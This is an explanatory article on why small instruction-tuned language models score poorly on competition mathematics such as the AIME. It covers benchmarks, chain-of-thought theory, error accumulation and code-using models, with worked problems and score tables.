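# Why small language models score poorly on competition mathematics, and what instruction tuning changes

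## The models, the tests and the scores

A small language model has up to about 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop or a phone. Most such models do well on grade-school word problems and badly on competition mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, solves 78% of a standard set of grade-school problems but almost none of the problems in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

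Small models as a class no longer score poorly on competition mathematics, but ordinary instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained to do little more than answer requests, still do. Two specialised small models, Limite 1B and VibeThinker-3B, scored about 94% on the 2026 AIME with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 94.3% for the larger model in *VibeThinker-3B*. Any explanation of the low scores has to account for these two results.

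### Kinds of model

A language model is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the network processes the start of a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. Because the reward applies to one token at a time, it favours text that is locally plausible, which *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with a derivation that is valid as a whole. A solution with one wrong digit may differ from a correct one by a single token, but its answer is still wrong.

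Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it may write a solution or more problems, since pages that contain one problem often contain a list of them.

Instruction tuning trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers (for mathematics, mostly problems with worked solutions) and train the model to predict the answers, using the same next-token procedure as before. The names of instruction-tuned models often end in "Instruct", "Chat" or "it".

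Most of these models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. The chain is short if it is a plain textbook solution, and long if the model also explores, checks its work and backtracks. A reasoning model has been trained to write long chains. Its developers may have tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, which is called distillation, or used reinforcement learning, in which the model samples solutions and is rewarded when the final answer is correct. Both methods are part of post-training, which is all the training done after the base model is finished. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can work with or without long reasoning, because users can switch its thinking mode on or off.

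Parameter counts can be misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a share of their parameters for each token. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has about 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token.

### What a solver has to do

GSM8K is the easiest of the standard tests. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with about 8,500 problems by human writers, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The solver reads a short story, works out which quantities matter and carries out two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with nothing beyond early algebra. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

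MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from school competitions, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, and graded each from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Most cannot be solved by applying school methods directly, so the solver has to choose a suitable technique. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave several university students 20 problems each, with one hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. Many later evaluations use MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, because it takes less compute.

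Much of MATH comes from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are multiple-choice papers for high-school students, with 25 questions in 75 minutes, and the AMC 8 is a 40-minute version for middle schools (MAA, 2025). The AMC 12 covers algebra, counting, geometry, number theory and probability, and requires no calculus. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer none, according to Art of Problem Solving, a community site for competition mathematics. With five options, a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, less than a blank.

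High scorers on those papers go on to the AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 entrants and the top 5% of AMC 12 entrants. They have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless. The questions get harder through the paper, and the first few are at about the level of the AMC 12, according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*. AIME problems are level 5 on MATH's difficulty scale. The AIME I and AIME II are held each year. A student may sit only one, but evaluators of language models usually use both, which makes 30 problems.

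For example, one problem from 2024 gives positive numbers x, y and z satisfying log₂(x/yz) = 1/2, log₂(y/xz) = 1/3 and log₂(z/xy) = 1/4, and asks for m + n, where |log₂(x⁴y³z²)| = m/n in lowest terms. The problem is easier than it looks, because writing a, b and c for the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z turns the conditions into three linear equations, the first of which is a − b − c = 1/2. Elimination gives a = −7/24, b = −9/24 and c = −10/24, so |4a + 3b + 2c| = 25/8 and the answer is 33.

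The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder than the AIME. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models on a 30-problem version of its February round, where an answer may be a fraction, a root or a list instead of a whole number. The top 1% of human entrants score 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. Small reasoning models also score lower on HMMT. Xu and colleagues list SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, at 36.7% on the 2025 AIME and 26.0% on the 2025 HMMT.

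### Two problems worked through

Here is a problem in the style of GSM8K.

*A greengrocer buys 6 crates of 20 apples. She throws away 15 bruised apples and sells the rest in bags of 5, at $2 a bag. How much money does she take?*

The crates hold 6 × 20 = 120 apples. Removing the 15 bruised ones leaves 120 − 15 = 105. These fill 105 ÷ 5 = 21 bags, and 21 × $2 = $42.

The four steps follow the order of the story, and each sentence gives the numbers for the next operation. A solver can still go wrong by bagging all 120 apples or by miscalculating, but can solve the problem by reading and doing arithmetic, without having to come up with an idea.

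The other problem has the form of an early AIME question.

*How many positive integers n up to 1000 make n(n + 1) divisible by 30?*

The problem needs only everyday arithmetic, but the solver has to work out where to start. It helps to notice that 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, so n(n + 1) must be divisible by 2, 3 and 5, and each condition can be handled separately.

The product n(n + 1) is always divisible by 2, because one of two consecutive integers is even. For it to be divisible by 3, n or n + 1 must be a multiple of 3, so n must leave remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 3. Likewise, for it to be divisible by 5, n must leave remainder 0 or 4 when divided by 5.

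Both remainders repeat together every 15 integers, so it is enough to look at one block of 15 and combine the cases:

- remainder 0 by 3 and 0 by 5 gives remainder 0 by 15;
- remainder 0 by 3 and 4 by 5 gives remainder 9;
- remainder 2 by 3 and 0 by 5 gives remainder 5;
- remainder 2 by 3 and 4 by 5 gives remainder 14.

Every block of 15 consecutive integers therefore contains exactly four solutions. Since 1000 = 66 × 15 + 10, there are 66 full blocks, which contain 66 × 4 = 264 solutions. The remaining ten integers, 991 to 1000, have remainders 1 to 10 when divided by 15, and only 995 (remainder 5) and 999 (remainder 9) are solutions. The total is 264 + 2 = 266.

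A solver who counts only the cases where 30 divides n or 30 divides n + 1 gets 33 + 33 = 66. This misses every case in which the factors of 30 are split between the two numbers, such as n = 5, where 5 × 6 = 30. A solver who finds the pattern but takes a shortcut, 1000 × 4/15 ≈ 266.7, may round to 267. A solver who misses the pattern can still check a thousand products one by one, but this would take far too long in a three-hour exam, and a language model would have to write a very long text with a chance of error on every line.

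### How evaluators count, and how coarse the tests are

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The basic measure, pass@1, is the chance that one sampled solution is correct. Evaluators estimate it by sampling several solutions per problem and averaging the results. Balunovic and colleagues use four samples, and Xu and colleagues use 64 for their own model. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Cobbe and colleagues used it in 2021 under the name test@N.

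If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves one time in five has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A problem that the model has no chance of solving stays at zero with any number of attempts. So a large gap between pass@1 and pass@8 means that the model can solve many problems some of the time, although a user still has to recognise the correct solution among the wrong ones.

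Both patterns appear in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 models on the same tests. On the 2024 AIME, EngGPT2, an Italian reasoning model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, went from 53.3% at pass@1 to 73.3% at pass@8. Gemma-3-4B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, scored 13.3% on both measures, so the extra attempts solved no more problems. Its average over all eight attempts was 11.7%, which works out to 28 correct solutions in 32 attempts on four of the problems and none in 208 attempts on the other 26.

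One year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's measured score and the score it would get on an endless supply of similar problems. For N independent answers, each with probability p of being correct, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 30 problems and a score near 50%, that is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. Two models that score 10 points apart on one year's AIME may well be equally good.

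Sassella and colleagues ran EngGPT2 on the 2024 AIME in two configurations that differed only in the metrics they computed. The single-attempt scores were 40.0% and 53.3%, a difference of four problems. GSM8K scores vary far less, with standard errors of about 1 point, because the test has more than thirty times as many problems.

More attempts per problem reduce only part of this uncertainty. Four answers to each of 30 questions give N = 120 and a nominal standard error of 4.6 points, but the formula treats the four answers as independent, and a model that finds the key idea once will probably find it again. Repetition averages out the luck within each problem but not the luck in which 30 problems the organisers set. Balunovic and colleagues have some evidence that the luck in problem selection is tolerable, since the rankings of the models they tested had correlations above 80% across the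 AIME, HMMT and a third tournament, CMIMC.

The formula also understates the uncertainty when a model scores zero, because it gives a standard error of zero. A model with a true solve rate of 5% would miss all 60 problems from two years of the AIME about one time in twenty.

### Scores from simple arithmetic to the AIME

In *EasyMath*, Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025) tested 23 models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters on thirteen categories of everyday mathematics. The questions range from "What is 5 plus 3?" to one about a $40 shirt discounted by 20% and then by another 10%. The prompts contained no worked examples. Pythia-14M, the smallest model, scored 1.85%, SmolLM2-135M 28.8%, SmolLM2-360M 48.8% and Qwen2.5-0.5B 88.3%. AceMath-1.5B, which had specialised mathematical training, scored highest, at 95.7%.

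Scores at this scale depend a good deal on model size, but not only on size. Pythia-1.4B, an older model that only continues text, scored 16.8%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is nearly the same size, scored 93.1%. The scores are slightly inflated because the checker accepts the right value anywhere in a reply, and Karki and colleagues estimate that a wrong reply contains it by accident about 4% of the time. Scores for the smallest models also vary between runs. Ten repeat runs of SmolLM2-135M ranged from 20.8% to 26.8%, all below its headline score.

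In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a fine-tuned model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Gemma-3-4B now solves 81.6% with about 4 × 10⁹. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly projected that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, where the models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Both projections assumed that training methods and data would stay roughly constant, but methods and data have both changed since then.

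On MATH, scores fall steeply with difficulty. *DIFFCOT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four instruction-tuned models using a plain chain of thought, as a baseline for its new training method. Qwen3-4B solved 84.7% of GSM8K, then 59.3% of MATH's level 1, 35.0% of level 2, 21.6% of level 3, 10.5% of level 4 and 3.9% of level 5. The larger Qwen3-8B scored ten points higher at level 1 and one point higher at level 5. The drop from level to level is a safer finding than the absolute scores, which are probably too low as a general guide to these models. Qwen3-4B scored 60% on the AIME, whose problems count as level 5, when Sassella and colleagues ran it with long chains of thought.

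The table shows scores on GSM8K and the AIME. Scores are percentages, and a dash means that the source for that row does not give a score. The rows from Sassella and colleagues show single-attempt scores from the same set-up. Xu and colleagues took the scores of rival models from published reports and leaderboards, so the settings for those rows vary.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Reasoning model | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Source |
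|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva-7B-instruct | 7 | no | 9.0 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat | 16 | no | 51.5 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| FastwebMIIA-7B | 7 | no | 53.1 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| Velvet-14B | 14 | no | 61.0 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B | 8 | no | 69.0 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
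| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | no | 85.7 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3 | no | 77.9 | 0.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | no | 81.6 | 13.3 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | no | 90.7 | 13.3 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | yes | 86.8 | 60.0 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | yes | 94.3 | 63.3 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
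| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | yes | 92.5 | 76.7 | – | Sassella and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | yes | – | 36.7 | 41.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | yes | – | 79.8 | 84.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 21 | yes | – | 91.7 | 90.2 | Xu and colleagues |

The first six models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, scored 0.0% on the 2024 AIME as well. Sassella and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at every problem, or 480 attempts over the two years, and none was correct. Some replies lacked the required box around the answer, but when the evaluators read those replies by hand, they found the mathematics wrong in the vast majority of cases. Of the six, only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct competes with the leaders on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where it scored 85.7%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, solved one problem on the 2024 AIME and none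 on the 2025 AIME.

The two GPT-OSS-20B rows show the risk of comparing scores across sources. On the same 30 problems, the model scored 76.7% in one and 91.7% in the other, and Balunovic and colleagues measured 89.2%. Both higher figures come from runs at the model's high reasoning-effort setting, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The lowest figure has a standard error of about 8 points, which may account for some of the rest.

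Parameter count is a poor guide to how these models score. Gemma-3-12B beats Gemma-3-4B by nine points on GSM8K but ties with it on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-4B beats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model twice its size. Reasoning training is a much better guide. Of the 16 models Sassella and colleagues compare, the five reasoning models score between 30.0% and 76.7% on the 2025 AIME in a single attempt, and the other eleven score between 0% and 26.7%. The two groups do not overlap on the 2024 AIME either. They do overlap on GSM8K, where Gemma-3-12B beats Qwen3-4B despite having no reasoning training. The groups also differ in pretraining data and age, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the long chains of thought themselves.

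## Chain of thought: what written steps add, and how errors accumulate

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and they score far higher on the AIME than models of the same size that write short ones. This is partly because writing down intermediate results lets a model carry out a long sequence of operations that it could not complete if it answered at once. But every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so a long solution is worth writing only if the model rarely makes mistakes or notices when it has.

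### What a model can compute before it writes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer predicts each token by passing information once through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical small model. In every layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward step computes with it. The model therefore does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a competition problem.

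A single pass through a model can do many calculations in parallel but few in sequence. To add sixteen numbers, a model can add eight pairs at the same time, then add the eight sums in four pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds. Suppose instead that it has to start from 3 and square sixteen times, keeping only the remainder on division by some large number after each squaring. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the obvious method takes sixteen rounds. Each round uses some of the model's layers, and the number of layers doesn't increase when the problem gets longer.

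Writing out the steps gets around this, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text and the next pass can start from it. In the greengrocer's problem above, a model that answers at once has to work out (6 × 20 − 15) ÷ 5 × 2 in one pass, even though each operation needs the result of the one before. If it writes 120, 105 and 21 along the way, it has only one operation to do at a time.

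In complexity theory, circuit depth is the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations in a network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies this idea to language models, where the relevant depth is between one written token and the next.

### What the theorems prove

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, made the argument precise for two basic tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations with as many unknowns as equations. The 2024 AIME problem about logarithms becomes the second task after the substitution. Feng and colleagues did all the arithmetic modulo a fixed prime so that every number could be a single token.

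They proved that a transformer of fixed depth cannot answer either task directly once the problems are long enough, unless the network grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. A transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can do no more than a circuit of simple logic gates with a fixed number of layers (the class TC⁰). Both tasks are at least as hard as the problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. The result assumes that the two classes differ, which complexity theorists widely believe.

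Transformers with very few layers can evaluate expressions of any length and solve any number of equations if they write out their working in ordinary mathematical notation. Feng and colleagues constructed one with five layers for the first task and one with four layers for the second. Each written step becomes part of the input, so the network's effective depth grows in proportion to the length of the solution.

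They also trained transformers on the two tasks and on two textbook exercises in dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. Models that had to give the answer directly failed on all four, with accuracy mostly below 60%. Models that learned from step-by-step solutions succeeded and also handled inputs longer than any in their training data.

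*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to a much wider range of problems. Its model of a transformer rounds every number to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. By writing T intermediate tokens, such a network can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. Without intermediate tokens, it cannot take a majority vote over a long list of zeros and ones.

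The experiments covered four tasks. Modular addition splits into parts that a network can do in parallel, but composing permutations, squaring repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit apparently do not. On those three tasks, transformers without a chain of thought either needed a huge number of layers or failed altogether, while transformers with one succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

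The chain has to be long enough to help. In Li and colleagues' model, a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds nothing. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) has a similar result under different assumptions. With a logarithmic chain, a transformer still can't decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, but a chain that grows in proportion to the input does add power.

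These proofs are about what some transformer could do, while *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests what trained transformers can do without their chains. The task was to combine a long sequence of elements of a finite group, such as permutations. Small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every input length with a chain, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Open-weight reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their chains, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

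Several short attempts may not make up for one long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that a long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones, using the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. This may partly explain why Gemma-3-4B did no better on the 2024 AIME with eight attempts at each problem than with one.

The constructions need only four or five layers to carry out a long calculation, which suggests that a shortage of parameters does not by itself prevent a small model from doing so. The shortage may still prevent the model from choosing the right calculation, which the theorems do not cover.

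The theorems guarantee that a particular model runs out of depth at some problem length, but not at which one, and a grade-school problem with four operations may be much shorter than that. Nor do they guarantee that training finds the right weights. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof by Kraus and colleagues that limits what a transformer with a chain can learn. Under common assumptions, if what it learns must generalize to longer inputs, it stays within TC⁰, the class that a chain was supposed to take it beyond. This is in slight tension with the results of Feng and colleagues, whose models did generalize to longer inputs, but the findings are compatible because a proof about all lengths does not rule out success at the lengths in an experiment.

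### The 2021 experiment on GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues measured the value of written steps when they introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on the training problems and their human-written solutions, using models of 3, 6, 12 and 175 billion parameters and varying the number of training problems. At test time, each model wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, and only the final answer counted.

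The 175-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller ones, and more training problems helped too. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after Cobbe and colleagues tuned it on full solutions, but 5.2% when they tuned it to give the final answer with no working.

That fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of the steps alone. The models that wrote steps also had a calculator, and a model that writes only an answer has no step at which to use one.

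Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated to 10¹⁶ parameters from the same experiment, assuming that the score would keep rising by the same amount every time the number of parameters multiplied by a given factor. On that trend, a model would need to be about 57,000 times the size of their largest to solve 80% of the problems. They also estimated that the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least 100 times as many training problems, or at least 750,000, to reach the same score.

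General-purpose models now pass 80% at about 4 billion parameters, 2.5 million times fewer than the extrapolation gave.

### From prompting to tuning

In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a model can write useful steps without any tuning if its prompt contains a few worked examples. This method, chain-of-thought prompting, helped only very large models. Smaller ones wrote fluent steps but did not answer more questions correctly.

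Flan, another Google project from 2022, brought the benefit of written steps to smaller models by including worked solutions in its instruction-tuning data. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model had already gained a lot from written steps after being tuned on them. Developers now routinely tune small models on worked solutions, and the claim that a chain of thought only helps very large models is out of date.

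Writing out steps seems to matter at least as much as what the examples teach, as the argument from serial computation would suggest. Li and colleagues point out that the instruction "let's think step by step" improves results without any examples, and that examples with incorrect reasoning also help. Neither observation fits well with the explanation that the benefit comes from examples showing the model how to approach a problem.

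### How errors accumulate

Cobbe and colleagues thought in 2021 that a model writing one token after another had no way to correct its errors, and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. If the model never repairs an error, and each step is correct with probability p independently of the others, then a solution with n steps is correct with probability pⁿ, which falls as n grows.

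| Chance that a step is correct | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 99.5% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Reducing the error rate per step from 2% to 0.5% raises the chance of success by 7 points on a five-step problem and by 37 points on a forty-step problem. Two models with similar scores on grade-school problems can therefore score very differently on longer ones. A solution has a 50% chance of being correct at roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That is about 35 steps at 98% accuracy and about 140 at 99.5%.

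In an early measurement, the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, fell by a factor of 2 to 3 with every extra operation in a set of artificial programming tasks, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). That corresponds to a p between 0.33 and 0.5 in the formula. The paper presents the decline as evidence of the limit on what a model can compute in one pass. But Codex wrote its programs token by token, so accumulated errors would explain the decline about as well.

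The formula overestimates how well ordinary instruction-tuned models do on the AIME. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves 85.7% of GSM8K. If a typical problem there takes five steps, the model gets each step right about 97% of the time. At that rate it would solve 29% of forty-step problems and 5% of hundred-step problems. Sassella and colleagues gave it 480 attempts at AIME problems, so it should have solved about 140 if each took forty steps, or 22 if each took a hundred, but it solved none. Errors accumulating at the grade-school rate cannot explain this result. Either the steps of an AIME solution are much harder than those of a grade-school problem, or the model does not find the right steps to take.

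The formula underestimates the accuracy of reasoning models because it treats every error as final. In a long chain of thought, a model can check its steps and redo those that fail. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance that a step ends up correct rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). A model with p = 0.98 that repairs three errors out of four does as well as a model with p = 0.995 without repairs, and its chance of solving a forty-step problem rises from 45% to 82%. Small models may not check well enough to gain this much, and checking also uses tokens and may lead a model to change a step that was right.

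Real steps also depend on one another and vary in difficulty. A model that misreads the problem gets many later steps wrong, while an error in a side calculation may not affect the answer. The formula is most useful for showing how quickly small differences in reliability grow.

Cobbe and colleagues dealt with errors by choosing among finished solutions rather than repairing the errors. The tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier, another model of the same size, estimated the probability that each was correct. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues compared to making the model 30 times larger.

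Two details of that experiment matter for any method that picks from many attempts. Cobbe and colleagues tuned the model that wrote the solutions for only two passes through the training data, because with more passes its solutions became too similar. Scores began to fall when there were more than about 400 solutions to choose from, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

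### Arithmetic slips and errors in setting up

A solver can get a word problem wrong by setting up the wrong calculation, or by setting up the right one and miscalculating. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, scored these two skills separately. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. Without written steps, the models were limited far more by arithmetic than by setting up the calculation. Written steps helped mainly with the arithmetic and made little difference to the set-up.

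The argument from serial computation roughly predicts this. In the greengrocer's problem, a model can get the expression (6 × 20 − 15) ÷ 5 × 2 mostly by reading, which a transformer does well in parallel. Evaluating the expression takes four operations that depend on one another, and is a small case of the arithmetic task that Feng and colleagues analysed.

Cheng and colleagues also used causal patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes accordingly. They found that even in a single pass, the models first form a representation of the calculation and then carry it out, and that this representation can be transferred from one problem to another.

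Once a model writes steps and has a calculator, most of the remaining errors should be in the set-up. Some of the sample solutions that Cobbe and colleagues published contain set-up errors. In one problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms. The model has to find how much food they need for a week, which is 147 kilograms. The tuned 6-billion model calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 2 × 7 = 14 and answered 49, leaving out the number of German Shepherds and the amount each bulldog eats. The tuned 175-billion model left out the number of dogs of both breeds and answered 56. Neither made an arithmetic mistake. Cobbe and colleagues picked the samples partly for variety, so these cases do not show how common such errors were.

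The findings of Cheng and colleagues probably do not carry over to competition problems, where the set-up is the hard part. In the problem above about n(n + 1) and 30, a solver who misses some of the cases gets the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Calculators and code

Cobbe and colleagues used a simple calculator in their 2021 experiment. They added a marked-up version of each calculation to the training solutions, so the tuned models learned to write the same marks. Whenever a model wrote a marked calculation during the test, a program computed the result and inserted it instead of letting the model write its own. Larger models made fewer arithmetic mistakes, but models of every size made enough of them for the calculator to be useful.

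Newer systems let the model write and run programs. The model reasons in words, writes a few lines of code and pauses while a separate computer runs them. The output goes into the text, and the model continues from there. It can do this dozens of times in one solution.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, trained models of several sizes to work this way. They started from long chains of thought in plain text and had a stronger model replace the heavy calculations with code, leaving the simple ones in words. They then ran the code, replaced the stronger model's guessed results with the real ones, and added examples in which a program fails and the model fixes it. They tuned the models on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for using code to reach them.

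Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, used a method called CoRT to teach an existing reasoning model to use code. For their small model, they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows AIME scores for small models, in percent. The figures for the DeepSeek, DeepScaleR and CoRT models come from Li, Tang and colleagues, and the others come from Luo and colleagues.

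| Model | Uses code | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | no | 28.8 | 21.8 |
| CoRT-1.5B, after tuning | yes | 30.6 | 25.0 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, after reinforcement learning | no | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| CoRT-1.5B, after reinforcement learning | yes | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | no | 52.0 | 35.3 |
| OpenReasoning-1.5B | no | 55.5 | 45.6 |
| AgentMath-1.7B | yes | 59.6 | 48.1 |

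AgentMath-1.7B beats the text-only OpenReasoning-1.5B by about four points on the 2024 AIME, or little more than one problem, and it started from a different, slightly larger base model. It shares a base model with Qwen3-1.7B and beats it by 8 points on the 2024 AIME and 13 on the 2025 AIME, but the two models were trained differently after that. None of these differences can be attributed to code alone.

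The results for CoRT suggest a small effect on accuracy at this size. After reinforcement learning, CoRT-1.5B scored 3.1 points higher than the text-only DeepScaleR-1.5B on the 2024 AIME and 0.2 points higher on the 2025 AIME, but slightly lower on MATH-500 (87.3% against 87.8%). The reduction in length was clearer. Li, Tang and colleagues report that their method roughly halved the number of tokens the 1.5B model used on AIME problems.

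Luo and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, which is too large to count as a small model. They tuned it on 20,000 solutions, once in plain text and once with code. On the 2024 AIME, the text version scored 57.1% and the code version 60.5%. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 68.7% and 76.2%, and the code version needed about 400 training steps while the text version needed about 1,600. On the 2025 AIME, the code version led by 4 points after tuning and by 10 after reinforcement learning. Its lead after tuning was about one problem per exam, but it scored higher in all four comparisons.

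Training on solutions that include code can also make a model worse. When Luo and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on their first set of these solutions, it scored 35.3% on the 2024 AIME, 22 points lower than with plain text. Many of the solutions had inconsistent formatting or programs that did not run. Correcting these faults and replacing guessed program outputs with real ones raised the score to 56.3%, still slightly below plain text. The code version scored higher than plain text only after they added examples of fixing failed programs and stopped training the model to predict the programs' output.

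Reasoning models also tend to use code badly unless they learn when to rely on it. Li, Tang and colleagues found that a model would often work through a long calculation in words before writing any code, then check the computer's result by hand. They inserted short remarks at these points in 30 solutions, for example that there was no need to doubt Python's arithmetic, and began training on these solutions. With this change, a 32-billion-parameter model used about 30% fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

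Code lets a model check many cases as well as do exact arithmetic. A three-line program can test every n up to 1000 and find that 266 of them make n(n + 1) divisible by 30, without any reasoning about remainders. Many AIME problems ask for a count or a sum that a program can find by trying the cases. Students sit the exam without calculators, so a model that runs code is taking an easier test than a student or a text-only model, and its score is not directly comparable with theirs. Code also helps much stronger models. In the scores that Luo and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools to 99.5% with them.

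## Slips, missing knowledge and unguided search

Accumulated slips cannot explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved no AIME problems. A model may also lack a fact or idea that the solution needs, try cases one by one when a short argument would do, or misread the question. Researchers distinguish these causes by changing one thing, such as adding a hint or rewording the question, and counting how many more solutions are correct.

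### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, measure how promising an unfinished solution is. They stop a model partway through a problem and call the problem plus the text so far a state, s. From that state they sample N continuations, normally eight, and let each one run to a final answer. The value of the state is the share of continuations that get the answer right:

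V(s) = (number of correct continuations) / N.

Before the model has written anything, V(s) is just an estimate of pass@1 for that problem.

An execution bottleneck is a state from which the model can reach the right answer by its own reasoning, but not reliably. A knowledge bottleneck is a state from which the model's own further reasoning does not reach the right answer, because it lacks the necessary information or cannot retrieve or use it. In practice, Lee and colleagues classify a state as an execution bottleneck if at least one of eight attempts succeeds (V(s) > 0) and as a knowledge bottleneck if none does (V(s) = 0).

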